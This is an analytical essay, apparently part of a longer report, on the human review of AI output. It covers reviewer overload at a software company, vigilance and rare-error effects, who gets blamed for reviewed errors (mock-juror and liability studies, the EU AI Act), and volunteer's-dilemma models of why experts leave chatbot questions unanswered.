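Many developers in Newman and colleagues' survey found it harder to keep up with reviews, and one company's records show how fast the volume can grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

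The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers submitted 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. After applying stricter controls for other changes in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase, approximately, to AI. They are more confident that AI raised the number of requests than they are about the size of the increase.

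Whatever caused the increase, the load per reviewer roughly doubled, because the company's total volume of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing rose by a factor of only 1.5.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
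| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the growth in code that no person reviews. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If there are now 310 for every original 100, about 99 have none, nine times as many. The doubled load per reviewer, however, probably overstates the increase in work done, because it divides all pull requests among the reviewers, including those no person reviewed. Counting only pull requests that a person reviewed, the load per reviewer rose to about 1.6 times its original level.

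The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention and simply approved the rest. Some of those approvals may have come after the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing to comment on.

Individual items did not get quicker either. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. That time includes waiting as well as work.

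### What do flat merge and revert rates show?

The company's merge rate (the share of pull requests that become part of the product) drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the share of unmerged work rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, earlier changes declined slightly.

He and colleagues treat these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but the figures don't show that review remained as good as before. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, and lenient reviewers will merge bad code too. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review, but they count only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A developer who finds a bug three months later will usually fix it rather than revert the original change. The revert share can also fall while reverts increase, if the total number of pull requests grows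 faster. Here, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to fix bugs soon after an AI-labelled change. They found no sign that they did, but they looked only at fixes by the same author in the same code repository within 14 days. Slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, would not appear in any of these measures.

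Flat rates fit two more favourable explanations as well as they fit a hidden decline. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may have been catching little. Experienced engineers could check for a decline by closely examining a random sample of merged changes from before and after.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether AI code gets less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the AI projects of 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests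 written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster than those from core members.

### Long reports and tired reviewers

The gap between the time spent writing and the time spent checking may be even larger for long documents. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a comment article from Victoria University of Wellington, Tate and Yang describe colleagues who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on subjects they know little about. A domain expert then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang say the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and these proportions have now reversed. Sometimes reviewers give up and "let it go".

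Their account is based on an industry panel for business students and conversations with unnamed organisations. Nobody timed the work, so the 80% and 20% are best taken as an experienced person's impression. The mechanism is believable, and He and colleagues' figures point the same way. The account is evidence that the problem exists in some offices, but it doesn't show how common it is.

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Those who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk. Rates were 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering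 and about 9% in management, according to ITPro. The condition was associated with more errors and a stronger intention to quit.

Only 14% of respondents said they had ever had this experience. The definition also names AI as the cause of the tiredness, so anyone who says yes is also blaming AI. And we can't tell from a single survey whether oversight exhausts people or whether people with exhausting jobs end up overseeing more AI. The result is consistent with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which many developers found coding agents both a relief and a strain.

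### Long watches and rare errors

A reviewer can lose attention without feeling tired. People detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, when the British military wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial, responding whenever it made a double jump. They began to miss more of the double jumps within the first half hour.

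The effect is less certain in professional work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a trial covering more than a million women in English breast screening. The two specialists who read each batch of X-rays went through it in opposite orders. If both tired towards the end, this should have helped, since each would be fresh for the cases the other read last. It made no difference to the number of cancers they found. Reviewing AI answers is more like reading X-rays in batches than watching a dial, so a reviewer's performance may not decline steeply over a session.

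The concern that reviewers will miss rare errors is better supported. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had laboratory volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to say that nothing is there.

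This effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases as a separate set in which half had cancer, they missed 12%. None of these experiments involved AI-written text, which a reviewer has to understand rather than scan, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for such text.

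*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper, applies the idea to AI. The number of errors that get past review is the number of items, times the share that contain an error, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and the reviewer misses 15% of the errors, she catches 85 and lets 15 through. If a better model gets 1% wrong and she misses 30% of the errors, she catches seven and lets three through.

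These numbers are invented, but they show that the rare-error effect doesn't necessarily make better AI more dangerous. Fewer errors reach users unless the volume grows more than fivefold. But the reviewer's return on her time falls, since she still reads 1,000 answers and finds seven errors instead of 85. This is one reason it costs more to motivate attention as AI improves.

Time pressure also makes reviews worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This evidence comes from professionals doing real work, but it predates AI-written applications and concerns time per application rather than fatigue.

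### Why does reviewing save work in some places?

AI drafts save time most clearly when they replace a lot of writing. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* compared ways of producing leaflets on jaw disorders. Clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text from scratch and 5.1 minutes to review an AI version, a saving of 72% over 15 topics. The reviewed leaflets were as accurate as those written entirely by clinicians. A doctor saves far less time on a two-sentence reply to a patient, because reading the draft can take almost as long as writing the reply.

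AMIE's doctors also saved time, because they didn't have to conduct the interview. Reviewing the chatbot's drafts was apparently about as much work as reviewing a colleague's. Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseeing doctors saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 58% of messages from human doctors working under the same rules and 45% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

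The other large difference is who controls the volume of work. Naito argues that submissions will exceed what reviewers can handle where anyone can submit, as with patents or scientific papers. He exempts AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the number of patients limits the work. The software company falls in between, since it chose its own target and could also have set one for review. Even in a hospital, the number of patients limits the work only if the AI drafts replies that somebody was going to write anyway. The New York system produced text for thousands of messages that needed no answer, and a health chatbot available all night may attract questions that patients would not have phoned about.

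## Who is blamed when a reviewed answer is wrong?

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for a particular patient, and the nurse who checks its answers approves the message. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier industrial disasters, uses a case like this to argue that people will blame the nurse for missing the error rather than the chatbot for making it.

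The nurse is accountable for the answers she reviews, meaning she may have to justify them and bear consequences for them. An injured patient might sue her for negligence, and she could be found liable, or legally responsible, for the harm. Her employer might discipline her for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone sues, and her colleagues might think less of her even if the answer harmed nobody. ASHABot's ANMs mostly feared this loss of standing.

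Doctors talk more about lawsuits. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents were concerned about accountability for an AI misdiagnosis. The share ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys, so the pooled average means little. Familiarity with AI may explain part of the range. In one group, 77% were familiar with AI and 19% raised the concern, while in a broadly similar group, 28% were familiar with it and 85% raised the concern.

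*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes how radiologists' concerns about liability changed in one British hospital service. Before the service introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays, liability was their main ethical and legal concern. After using the software, they were comfortable overriding it and expected no more legal trouble than before. However, experiments with mock jurors give some reason to doubt that expectation.

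### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this kind of misplaced blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. She attributes the accident mainly to how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its own certification, so the only failure that could be identified was the pilots'.

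An expert reviewer could be blamed in the same way. A hospital may test its chatbot's accuracy and hire a qualified nurse to review its answers, but not test how many errors she catches when she checks 200 a day. If a wrong answer then harms a patient, the log will show that the chatbot performed within its known error rate and that the nurse approved the answer.

The crumple zone concept applies only if the person blamed lacked real control. A reviewer who had the time, information and authority to correct an answer but approved it unread is not a crumple zone just because she was the last person to handle it. Elish's evidence comes from high-profile accidents and their press coverage, so it can show how blame is misplaced but not how often this happens.

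### Do people blame the human or the AI?

In four experiments, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human employee more responsible for a mistake when the employee's teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. One might expect people to blame the machine instead, since many distrust AI and most are good at excusing themselves. Participants read about a two-member team in a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was a human employee, and the other was an AI system for some participants and a second person for others. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants then rated the human employee's responsibility from 0 to 100.

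| Experiment | Participants | Whom they judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both parts | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both parts | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

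Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy. People see the AI as carrying out instructions within limits set by others, so they look for the person who could have questioned it.

The studies were not preregistered, and participants only imagined the situation. The employee was also an equal partner rather than someone appointed to check the AI's work. An employee with a formal duty to catch errors would presumably be blamed more, but these experiments did not test that.

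Reviewers may feel less responsible than others think they are. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen listed six possible actions, but an AI system could grey out some of them as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but there was no detectable difference among those with two, four or six.

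All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, presumably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it can't make anyone genuinely responsible. Similarly, an expert who can only approve an answer or leave a patient without one may feel that the decision was never hers, even though everyone else sees that she was the only human involved.

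### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest take years, so researchers ask members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. They read about a radiologist who failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and about another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. These are the results for the brain scan:

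| What participants were told | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its all-clears are wrong at a stated rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but was blamed slightly less after agreeing with a mistaken AI and considerably more after disagreeing with a correct one. Giving people information about the AI's errors reduced the blame. Bernstein suggests this is because people otherwise tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

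Hindsight probably contributes. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. An AI flag points out the abnormality before the patient comes to harm. Some hospitals also store the flags permanently with the images, where a lawyer could find them.

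A follow-up study suggests that the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about the same missed bleed, which AI had correctly flagged. For one group, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. For the other, he interpreted it first without AI and then again with the flag. Of the participants who read about a single reading, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient. With two readings, 74 of 140 (53%) did. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* calls the first group "almost 50% more likely" to do so, but the counts give 41%.)

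The double reading didn't help the patient, since the radiologist was wrong both times. But it showed that he had formed his own opinion, which brought the share siding with the patient close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. The benefit may come simply from having the radiologist's opinion on record before the AI's result is available. Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer, so a hospital would need more of its radiologists' time to get this legal protection.

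These percentages summarize individual opinions about a short written case. A real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides and deliberates, which could make the effect of AI smaller or larger.

### Following the AI or overriding it

A doctor is in a double bind if she may be blamed both for following AI advice and for overriding it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with a fictional ovarian cancer case. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. The analysis included about 1,350 American adults who passed comprehension checks.

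Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In Germany, courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinion often decides a case, so the physicians' views matter more there than those of the public. Participants in both studies rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

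| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

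All four groups gave their lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice, but these doctors also gave a nonstandard dose, so two things counted against them. A more informative comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support. Among Americans in 2020, ratings were 1.22 points higher with that support for either dose (5.77 against 4.55, and 5.09 against 3.87). In 2023 the difference was only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern held up, but the difference shrank by about two-thirds. Public attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed.

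German physicians also gave the AI's support some weight, though they were more forgiving overall. The AI's support raised their rating of a nonstandard dose by 0.76 points. It raised their rating of a standard dose by 0.24 points, which could be due to chance.

Doctors therefore face a double bind mainly when the AI recommends an unusual treatment. American participants judged accepting and rejecting such advice about equally reasonable, but neither protected the doctor from blame as well as giving standard treatment that the AI had recommended. When the AI recommends the usual treatment, the doctor's safest course is to agree. Agreeing with the AI was also safer in the radiology experiments, although none of the published comparisons includes a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed someone.

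This gives reviewers a selfish reason for overreliance, which means accepting an AI output when their own judgement would have been better. A radiologist who thinks a flag is mistaken can order another scan with little consequence for herself. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, points out that the patient then endures the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays more for health care.

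The experiments cover only part of a doctor's legal risk, because each began with a patient who had already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues note that the overall risk also depends on how likely harm is. A doctor who is sure that the AI's standard advice would injure her patient may therefore be legally safer rejecting it.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between two organisations. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system or puts its name to it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

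Under Article 26, the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months.

Neither article places a duty on the reviewer personally. Her obligations come from her employment contract and the standards of her profession. The deployer must give her "support", but the duty doesn't include a figure such as a minimum time per case, so an overworked reviewer might find it hard to show that her employer had broken the rule. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found similarly vague calls for human oversight, which don't specify who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

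These obligations don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Some accounts still give the original date of 2 August 2026. A chatbot that only provides general health information may fall outside both groups.

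California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law places this duty on the insurer. The insurer can still let software approve claims, so clinicians need to review only the decisions that could deprive a patient of care. As in Europe, the law sets no minimum review time, and a clinician's signature on a denial is little evidence that they read the file.

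American courts can also hold an organisation liable for the people it appoints. Gabison and Xian (2025) describe the main grounds for liability in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Their paper discusses companies that delegate work to AI agents, but the rules were developed for human workers. An organisation is liable for negligent selection if it appoints someone without reasonable care, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor them. It can also be vicariously liable, meaning it is responsible for an employee's wrongful act on the job even if it did nothing wrong itself.

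A company is not normally vicariously liable for the actions of independent contractors. A company that pays freelance experts per answer may therefore bear less of the risk than a hospital that uses its own staff, while the freelancers bear more. A court may still treat someone the contract calls a contractor as an employee, because it also considers how much control the company actually exercises.

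### Does accountability make reviewers more careful?

People often defend personal accountability by arguing that a reviewer who might have to answer for a mistake will check more carefully. The classic test of this claim is Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the aid did not report (errors of omission) and to follow the aid despite contrary evidence (errors of commission).

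In one experiment, students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not reduce errors. So a reviewer who is accountable mainly for the length of her queue has little reason to check more carefully.

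The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In a later analysis, they found that only the pilots' own feeling of accountability was associated with better results. That feeling may not have caused the better results, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Expert reviewers resemble pilots more than students, and most already have a professional conscience, so the threat of blame may add little.

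The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of it do not improve judgement. For accountability to improve judgement, people must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose opinion they do not know. They must also be under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. People tend to adopt the audience's opinion if they can guess it; otherwise, they have to anticipate objections from all sides.

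In a National Academies volume on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers add that accountability can push private thinking towards either self-criticism or self-justification. The direction may depend partly on whether the audience cares how a judgement was reached or only whether it was accurate. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability affected advertising professionals quite differently from participants in laboratory studies. In a simulated meeting, accountable professionals did not always emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes preferred information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to.

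Expert reviewers rarely work under Tetlock's conditions. They know in advance that someone might hold them responsible, but they usually have to explain themselves only after a complaint, when they have a past decision to defend. They can often guess what their employer wants, which may be a short queue and few disagreements with an expensive system. They may also have learned the lesson of the mock-juror studies, that agreeing with the AI is safer. Accountability of this kind could easily make reviewers look more cautious while they exercise less independent judgement.

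There is little evidence on current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its size and persistence appear to vary with accountability, among other things. This is compatible with the older work but doesn't show which form of accountability helps. Researchers could test this by giving professionals AI-drafted answers with known errors and randomly assigning them to justify their method, the outcome, or nothing.

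### Sharing responsibility and protecting the reviewer

Making others share the responsibility is one way to relieve reviewers, but radiologists are divided on whether this will happen. In a European Society of Radiology survey, also cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Gabison and Xian mention the principle from the economics of law that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. On that principle, a manufacturer should usually be liable for an error that its chatbot repeats to thousands of people, and a hospital for giving one nurse too many answers to check. The reviewer would be liable for errors that she had a fair chance to catch.

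Manufacturers object that they cannot foresee how customers will use their systems, and may try to exclude liability in their contracts. Sharing responsibility can also weaken the incentive to check, since each party may leave the work to the others. A hospital could limit this problem by giving each party a separate duty. For example, the manufacturer could be responsible for reporting error rates and a named manager for workload.

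Indemnity is a promise by the employer or an insurer to pay the reviewer's damages and legal costs. The National Health Service in England already covers clinical negligence claims against its hospital staff, yet radiologists in the British X-ray study felt vulnerable to liability even before the software arrived, perhaps because indemnity does not prevent an investigation, a disciplinary hearing or embarrassment among colleagues. Indemnity would have done little to ease the ANMs' main fear. It might also make some reviewers careless, though an employer can cover honest mistakes and still discipline people who approve answers without reading them. A policy may not cover volunteers and borrowed staff when they review for a chatbot, because this may not be part of their official job.

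Better records could show what the reviewer could have known. An approval log normally contains the answer, the reviewer's name and the time. It could also contain the AI's known error rate, the documents on the reviewer's screen, the number of answers waiting, and her opinion before she saw the AI's. The mock-juror studies suggest that recording the error rate and her initial opinion would help her defence. But experts have good reason to be wary, because an employer or lawyer can use the same record against them. CataractBot's doctors already felt they had to write like lawyers. Detailed logs also show how fast each person works, so an organisation would need firm rules about who may see them and for what purpose.

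None of this helps much if the reviewer has no time to review. Naito argues that real review is possible only if the total workload fits into the time reviewers have. Suppose a nurse has an hour to check 120 answers that need two minutes each. She can check 30 properly. If her employer expects all 120, she must leave 90 unread or skim everything, and making her more accountable does not give her the three extra hours she needs. Naito argues that when such overload persists, review becomes nominal, because reviewers must still sign off on more work than they can check. An organisation that wanted real review would hold back the other 90 answers or find more reviewers, and would let the nurse reject an answer without having to justify the delay.

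Giving reviewers authority to override an AI does not always help. In the drone experiment, participants' decisions were more accurate only when the AI left them a single action, and having two options was no better than having six. That AI was designed to make no mistakes until the last situation, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten. But if an AI system is much more reliable than the person overseeing it, giving that person more discretion could lead to worse decisions. The organisation might then do better to take responsibility for the AI's decisions itself than to appoint a reviewer mainly to take the blame.

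## Why do experts leave questions unanswered?

A chatbot's log doesn't show why an expert left a question unanswered. She may have had no time to reply. She may not have known the answer and not wanted to say so on record. Perhaps she knew the subject well, but the question left out information she needed to answer safely. Or she may have assumed that a colleague would reply.

Each reason predicts a different pattern, and an organisation could test for it by changing one thing for a random half of its experts:

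| Reason for silence | Where silence should be most common | Change that should bring replies |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Busy days and long answers, whatever the topic | Freeing the expert from another duty |
| Embarrassment | Topics on which she does badly in a private quiz | A way to decline that nobody else can see |
| Missing context | Vague questions, even on topics she knows well | The same question with the detail added |
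| Someone else may reply | Questions that go to many people | The same question sent to her alone |

ASHABot's ANMs refused most prompts before seeing the question, so missing context can't explain those refusals. When an ANM opened a question but didn't answer it, any of the four reasons could apply. In interviews with Ramjee and colleagues, ANMs mentioned workload, embarrassment and vague questions. None of the ANMs quoted in the paper said they were waiting for a colleague to reply, but people may not notice that this affects them.

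Some questions go unanswered by accident. Many ANMs regularly cleared their WhatsApp chats because their phones ran out of storage, so a question could easily have disappeared before they got to it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game that models the problem of waiting for a colleague. Any one member of a group can do something that benefits everybody. Each would rather someone else did it, but would rather do it herself than have nobody do it.

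Suppose a chatbot sends a question to n experts. Answering takes effort, which lowers an expert's utility by c, but she gains b if anyone answers, where b is larger than c. She gets b − c if she answers. If she stays silent, she gets b only if at least one of the other n − 1 experts answers, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1) when each of them answers independently with probability p.

In a symmetric equilibrium, all the experts answer with the same probability and none of them could do better by changing her behaviour. Answering and staying silent must then be equally attractive:

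b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

Solving this for p gives

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the chance that at least one expert answers is 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the effort of answering equals a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), each of two experts answers with a probability of 80%, and the question has a 96% chance of getting an answer. With 15 experts, each answers with a probability of only about 11%, and the chance of an answer falls to about 82%. The average number of answers is about 1.6 in both cases, but it varies more with 15 experts, so that sometimes four people answer and sometimes nobody does.

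The game also has equilibria in which one person always answers and the others never do, so the question is certain to get an answer and only one person has to do the work. Experts who can't talk to each other can't agree on who that should be, but a chatbot can settle it by naming someone.

The formula assumes that every expert values having a question answered more than the effort of answering it. An ANM may gain nothing when a colleague tells somebody else's ASHA about iron tablets. If answering takes more effort than it is worth to her, she does best to stay silent however many others receive the question, so sending it to fewer people won't get her to answer.

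### Do people behave as the formula predicts?

In experiments, people volunteer more than they should according to the formula. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and volunteering cost €5 or €8. In groups of 15, the formula predicts that about 5% will volunteer at the lower cost and under 2% at the higher. In fact 20% and 11% did. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whereas a third of the groups of three had none at the lower cost and 59% had none at the higher. (There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the evidence for very large groups is thin.)

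Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, even though each member was less likely to volunteer. They attribute this to randomness in people's choices. If a few people volunteer for no strategic reason, they make little difference to a group of three, but a large group will usually include one of them.

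Real work may weaken the effect of team size on individuals too. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people on a German online job platform to rate comments for hate speech. They then offered a second round in which everybody in a team would get €0.90 if at least one member did the work. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The workers did respond to incentives. Among those whose pay depended only on their own decision, 68% did the second round for the bonus and 27% did it for nothing. Team size mattered only in an additional experiment where workers learned that their ratings served no further purpose.

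The time a worker spent on the first round did not predict whether she volunteered. Workers who found the task exhausting, dull, upsetting or unimportant volunteered less. They reported these views afterwards, so some may have been justifying a refusal, but the pattern suggests that "no time" can be a polite way of saying that the work is tedious.

Workers who thought that somebody else would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the formula predicts. They may have assumed that others were like them. Still, this result is a reason to test a message such as "nobody has answered yet" before relying on it, because experts could take it to mean that ignoring the question is normal.

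### Why needing three answers is harder

ASHABot needed three relevant replies to settle a question, so one expert could not settle it alone. Her answer made a difference only if exactly two others gave relevant replies. If fewer did, her effort was wasted, and if more did, her answer was unnecessary.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analyse games of this kind. Silence from everybody is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to answer. There may also be an equilibrium in which people do answer. For three replies, the probability p must then satisfy

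[(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 2] × p² × (1 − p)^(n−3) = c/b

The left side is the chance that exactly two of the other experts reply. With 15 experts, it cannot exceed 0.29. If answering costs more than 29% of the benefit, the equation has no solution, and in the only symmetric equilibrium, no one replies. But when one answer is enough, there is some chance of a reply as long as the cost is below the benefit.

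With c/b = 0.2 again, the best equilibrium looks like this:

| Experts asked | One answer is enough: each replies | Chance of success | Three are necessary: each replies | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 76% | 91% |
| 15 | 11% | 82% | 24% | 72% |

Five experts do slightly better under the stricter rule because they can't leave the work to a single colleague. This only works if they expect each other to reply, which seems unlikely if they have seen earlier questions go unanswered. They must also know the rule. If 15 experts act as if one answer is enough, at least three will reply only about 22% of the time.

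The model accounts for the number of replies but not their content. A chatbot that also requires the replies to agree will fail more often, particularly on questions hard enough to divide experts.

### One named person or a whole group?

For *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) emailed 400 graduate students a message that appeared to come from a fellow student who couldn't find the university library's website. The message appeared to go to the recipient alone or to a list of 2, 15 or 50 people. The reply rate was 36% with one or two recipients listed and 14% with 15 or 50. Going from one recipient to two made no difference, and neither did going from 15 to 50.

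Most of the earlier studies that Blair and colleagues summarise had similar results. Markey asked for help in 400 chat rooms and waited longer for it when more people were present, but the delay nearly disappeared when he addressed someone by name. Barron and Yechiam got more replies, and more helpful ones, from people they emailed individually than from people they emailed in groups of five. Lewis and colleagues found no effect when they asked people to complete a survey, perhaps because everybody knows a survey needs many respondents.

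These results measure each recipient's chance of replying, but the person asking cares about getting any reply. If 15 people each have a 14% chance of replying, independently of each other, the chance of at least one reply is about 90%, compared with 36% when only one person is asked. A group email is wasteful, but it works when one reply is enough. The chance of at least three replies is only about 35%.

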